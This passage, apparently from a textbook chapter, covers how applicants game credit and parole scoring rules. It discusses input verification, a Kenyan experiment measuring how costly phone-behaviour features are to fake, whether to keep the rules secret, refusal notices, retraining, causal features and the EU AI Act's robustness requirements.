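A carmaker has to accept whatever image reaches the camera, but a lender or parole board chooses which facts to ask for, can check them, and decides how much each one counts.

### Checking the inputs

Verification compares what people say about themselves with records they don't control. In Garmaise's mortgage sample, reported assets just above a round number predicted late payment more strongly when nobody had verified them. Since January 2014, American rules have required most mortgage lenders to verify the income or assets they rely on. Lenders can also ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match, which exposes a synthetic identity built on someone else's number.

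Random checks may be enough to deter lying. Suppose an applicant gains 1 from being approved and loses 3 if caught lying. If the lender checks a random share q of applications, lying is worthwhile only when 1 − q is greater than 3q, so checking a quarter of them removes the incentive. An applicant who never intends to repay might value approval at 5, and the lender would have to check 62.5%. If the applicant loses nothing when caught, as may be true of someone using an invented identity, the lender has to check every application.

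Verification costs money, delays decisions and harms honest people without documents, such as a builder who works for cash. It also can't stop someone from paying down a card for a week to look better, because the reported balance is accurate. The lender can instead use a measure that is harder to change, such as average card use over twelve months. If a cardholder normally uses 90% of the limit and clears the balance for one monthly report, the latest figure falls to 0%, but the average falls only to 82.5%.

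When officers enter the answers, someone also needs to check the officers. Software that kept every version of an entry would have exposed the Virginia officer who tried different answers to see whether the recommendation changed, but it wouldn't catch an officer who chose the convenient answer before typing anything.

### Measuring what each feature costs to fake

Most features can be faked with some effort. A lender that knew how hard each one was to change could give less weight to the easy ones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a field experiment in Kenya that measured this difficulty and then tested a score built on the measurements. The experiment was modelled on *digital credit*, small loans that lenders approve using data on how applicants use their phones. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

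The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their behaviour. These covered calls, texts, the use of other apps, movement, battery charge, wifi connections and how often the screen was on. In some weeks participants earned a flat fee, so they had no reason to change their behaviour and the app recorded what they normally did. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 p.m. A few offers instead deducted money for each action.

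The size of the response reveals the cost. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ actions costs a person ½ × c × Δ², so each further action is harder than the last. Someone who earns β per action does best by choosing

Δ = β / c.

If a payment of 1 cent per call leads to two extra calls a week, c is 0.5. The table gives some of the estimates, and the full list is in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

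| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

Most of this ordering makes sense, because texts are cheaper than calls and making a call is easier than getting someone else to make one. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

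The highest estimates are not believable as literal costs. The formula puts the cost of using Gmail at least once in a week at about $52 for someone who doesn't normally use it, though doing so takes only a few taps. The estimation method raises the estimated cost when people respond little to payments, so a huge figure means only that the payments didn't noticeably change the behaviour. A lender with larger sums at stake shouldn't assume that nobody would fake the behaviour.

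### The cost-aware rule against an ordinary one

The researchers then built two kinds of rule to predict facts about participants, such as income. The ordinary rule used LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops the least useful features. It minimised the average squared error on normal behaviour. The cost-aware rule minimised

E[(y − α − β · (x + C⁻¹β))²],

where y is the correct payment, α a constant, x a person's normal behaviour, β the list of weights and C the table of that person's costs. The term C⁻¹β is the change in behaviour that the weights themselves provoke, so the calculation judges each set of weights by the data it would produce.

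If everyone made ten extra calls, the rule could subtract the same amount from every score and stay just as accurate. Gaming does harm when some people do it more than others, because a high score could then reflect either high income or skill at gaming. The behaviours that are easiest to change also varied most between people once the app paid for them, so a rule that accounts for how easily each behaviour can be changed generally relies on them less.

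For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.625 cents per call made, deducted 0.395 cents per text sent and added 0.065 cents per text received. The cost-aware rule still paid 0.542 cents per call but deducted only 0.107 cents per text sent. Instead of texts received, it used texts sent or received in the evening. By the researchers' formula, a typical person facing the ordinary rule would send 11 fewer texts a week and gain about 4.5 cents. Under the cost-aware rule, the same person would send three fewer and gain 0.3 cents. The gain is proportional to the square of the weight on texts sent, so cutting that weight to about a quarter removes over nine-tenths of the gain.

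In the final weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" that the user was, for instance, a high earner. Some participants learned only that, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the payments and what the researchers would have paid had they known the truth about each person. It pools all the predicted traits, including income, marital status and an intelligence test result.

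| Participants and rule | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Everyone, cost-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| People never paid earlier for a behaviour in the rule, ordinary rule | $5.12 | $4.68 |
| The same people, cost-aware rule | $4.41 | $4.11 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The error of a disclosed cost-aware rule was only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. With both rules disclosed, the cost-aware rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). With both hidden, its advantage was small and could easily have been due to chance. When nobody gamed the rules, the cost-aware rule's error was about 2% larger than the ordinary rule's.

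Björkegren and colleagues ran the check in the last two rows because they had estimated the costs partly from people who later faced the rules, which could have made the results look too good. In this smaller group, the cost-aware rule still did better under disclosure, but both rules had smaller errors when disclosed than when hidden. The figure for the hidden ordinary rule is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cost-aware rules withstand disclosure than of how much disclosure increases error. The estimate of that increase also changed between drafts. The 2023 version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put it at 17% for disclosing the ordinary rule and at less than 8% for switching from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed cost-aware one.

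The researchers chose traits for which the two rules differed noticeably, which probably made the cost-aware method look more useful than it would for a typical trait. For income alone, the difference under disclosure was not statistically significant. Phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income or test results, so the results might differ with a stronger model. Financial regulations also prevented the researchers from making real loans, and nobody had to repay anything.

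Payments in the experiment rose smoothly with the score, but a lender usually has a cut-off. Lv and colleagues argue that people who think they are just below a cut-off make small adjustments, while those far below it usually don't try. Estimates of how hard a score is to game could miss that difference if they are based on smooth payments.

Few lenders could run such an experiment for every feature. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In a simulation of a disclosed rule for predicting income, using the guesses gave about four-fifths of the improvement that using the measured costs did, but the guesses didn't help with the intelligence result. Even a rough idea of which features are easy to fake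 may be useful. Dropping all of those features is simpler still, but it discards information and can leave a rule with no predictive features.

### Keeping the rule secret

In Kenya, participants were less likely to change their behaviour in the direction a rule rewarded when the rule was secret. When they knew the rule, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. When they didn't, 61% went in the opposite direction. Participants had a week to respond and could earn up to $10, and the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a trait after showing them a disclosed rule for the same trait.

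A determined attacker can spend months working out a secret scoring rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a man who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Through this black-box attack he worked out the lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy delayed him, but it also gave the lender no reason to prepare for someone who knew the rule.

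Hiding a rule can cause mistakes even if nobody discovers it. In the earlier loan example, people with true scores of 600 or more deserve approval, and applicants can add up to 50 points. A published threshold of 650 produces no errors. But if the lender used 600 last year and moves to 650 without telling anyone, people with true scores from 600 to 649 will think they already qualify, add nothing and be refused.

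Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a general version of this. Applicants arrive one at a time, can't see the current rule, and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by

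1 / (1 − γ) or k,

depending on the setting, where k is the largest number of different true profiles that people could alter to look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The factor k arises because hidden rules make the data harder to learn from. An applicant who can see that they cannot get approved has no reason to change their profile, so the lender sees the true one. An applicant who has to guess the rule may change their profile anyway. The lender then sees a profile that could have started as any of k others, so it learns less from its mistake.

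These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, and they assume that some rule could classify everyone correctly, so they don't show that secrecy usually backfires. In the loan example, if applicants expect a cutoff of 650 and the lender secretly returns to 600, the lender makes no errors, because undeserving applicants think approval is too hard to get and deserving ones raise their scores more than they need to. Shao and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker learns the correct answer for everyone, including those it refuses. A real lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it would find its mistakes more slowly.

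### What a refused applicant must learn

American lenders can't keep their rules completely secret. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must normally respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and if it refuses, it must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and to disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score.

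In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must give reasons for their credit decisions even if their models are too complex to explain. That duty comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on the Bureau's guidance. The statute covers credit, so it gives no rights to a prisoner with a poor risk score.

These notices reveal much less than the Kenyan formula did. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender identify the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose someone applies to the invented lender with income half a standard deviation below average, utilisation one standard deviation above average and an average record of late payments. Income lowers this applicant's score by 0.3 and utilisation lowers it by 0.9, so the notice would list utilisation first. The lender need not disclose the weights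 or the threshold, or even whether the utilisation was too high or too low.

An honest applicant can use the reasons in a lender's notice to correct an error in the file or pay down a debt. Someone gaming the score also learns which feature to change, and people who share notices could learn more. The experiment in Kenya tested only full disclosure and near-total secrecy, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender loses by giving four short reasons. It suggests that lenders can explain more without losing too much accuracy if they first reduce the weight on features that are easy to fake.

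### Refitting the score

Designers who keep a model secret usually also retrain it. Retraining requires no theory of how people behave, and it also corrects for shifts that nobody intended, but a lender learns only from loans that have already gone bad. When Rajan and colleagues refitted their mortgage model every year, it still predicted far too few defaults.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which retraining never settles on a stable rule. They made the most predictive of three features the easiest to change, and made half of the people much better at gaming. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people responded. Refitting shifted weight to other features, people adjusted again, and the error was 1,491. The next refit produced nearly the original rule and an error of 4,215. The rules were still alternating after a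 thousand rounds, though each looked accurate on the data used to fit it. The rule that accounted for how easily people could change each feature had an error of 7.3 on the original data, much worse than the ordinary rule's, but its error was only 6.9 after people responded.

The researchers chose those numbers to make manipulation matter a great deal. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, the retrained model nearly matched the cost-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. For a lender whose loans take two years to go bad, four rounds could take eight years.

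Refitting can also undo a rule that accounts for how hard each feature is to fake. Once that rule is in use, people have little reason to fake the features it weights lightly, so those features look reliable in the new data. An ordinary refit would give them more weight again. To keep the protection, a lender has to account for the difficulty of faking in every refit.

### Features that cause the outcome

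A scoring rule that accounts for how easily people can change each feature discourages them from changing the easy ones, whether or not the change would improve the outcome. An institution may prefer to reward changes that do improve it. For example, if paying off debt makes people more likely to repay a loan, a lender benefits when applicants pay off debt to raise their scores.

John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), distinguish gaming, which changes only the score, from improvement, which also changes the outcome that the score predicts. To reward improvement, the institution must know which features affect the outcome. They prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding these causes, because anyone with a reliable method for designing such rules could use it to discover which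 of two related variables causes the other.

Past records seldom show whether changing a person's behaviour would change the outcome. In an earlier example, 90% of borrowers with low card utilisation repaid, compared with 60% of those with high utilisation. Two explanations fit these records equally well. Large balances may leave people too little money for their other payments, in which case paying down the card for good would raise a borrower's chance of repaying towards 90%. Or insecure work may cause both the large balances and the defaults, in which case a borrower who paid down the card would still have a 60% chance.

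To test whether lowering card balances makes borrowers more likely to repay, a lender could compare people with equally secure jobs, but it would need records of job security and everything else that affects both balances and repayment. Its records also leave out the people it refused. A more convincing test would be for the lender to pay down the cards of a randomly chosen half of the borrowers who use most of their credit limits, then compare how many in each half repaid. Even then, the result might not apply to people who clear their balances by spending less, because a gift may have a different effect.

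A causal feature can still reward the wrong effort if there is an easier way to change it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), where people divide limited effort among activities that each affect several features. Suppose a unit of effort spent on cutting household costs lowers both today's utilisation and the yearly average by 2 points. The same effort spent on a brief repayment lowers today's figure by 3 points and the average by almost nothing. A score that uses only today's figure rewards the brief repayment more, but one that gives both figures equal weight favours cutting costs, which is then worth 2 points against about 1.5 for the repayment.

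Adjusting the weights doesn't always work. If a year-long loan from a relative lowered both figures by 3 points for the same effort, every score that rewards low utilisation would favour the loan. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out exactly when such a substitute makes it impossible to encourage useful effort. They also prove that if a reasonable rule can encourage that effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so a lender doesn't need a complicated model for this purpose.

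Björkegren and colleagues note that restricting a score to causal features can make it less accurate, because features that don't cause the outcome may still help to predict it. In parole, many causes of reoffending may also lie in the past. TIGER's fixed items are hard for prisoners to game but give them no reason to change. By contrast, some items in PATTERN, the American federal prison system's risk score, give credit for completed programmes. If the programmes reduce reoffending, the credit encourages useful effort. But if completion predicted less reoffending only because motivated prisoners were more likely to enrol, the credit will attract others who gain little, and completion will become less predictive. A prison could test whether a programme works by offering scarce places at random and comparing how often prisoners who were and weren't offered a place reoffend after release.

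### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some developers to address manipulated inputs. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err.

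The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that help judges research or apply the law, and systems that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act's definition of those authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so the list could cover a European parole score. A separate article bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

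These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the credit and criminal-justice systems on the list. Systems in use before then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

Article 15 covers spoofing more clearly than gaming. A computed false application is clearly an input designed to make the model err. An applicant who briefly pays down a credit card has supplied a true figure and hasn't broken into any system, so it is less clear that the lender must guard against this. The article also doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or specify a test, so weak evidence might suffice, such as the Twente benchmark's high scores against attacks that had not been adapted to the retrained models.
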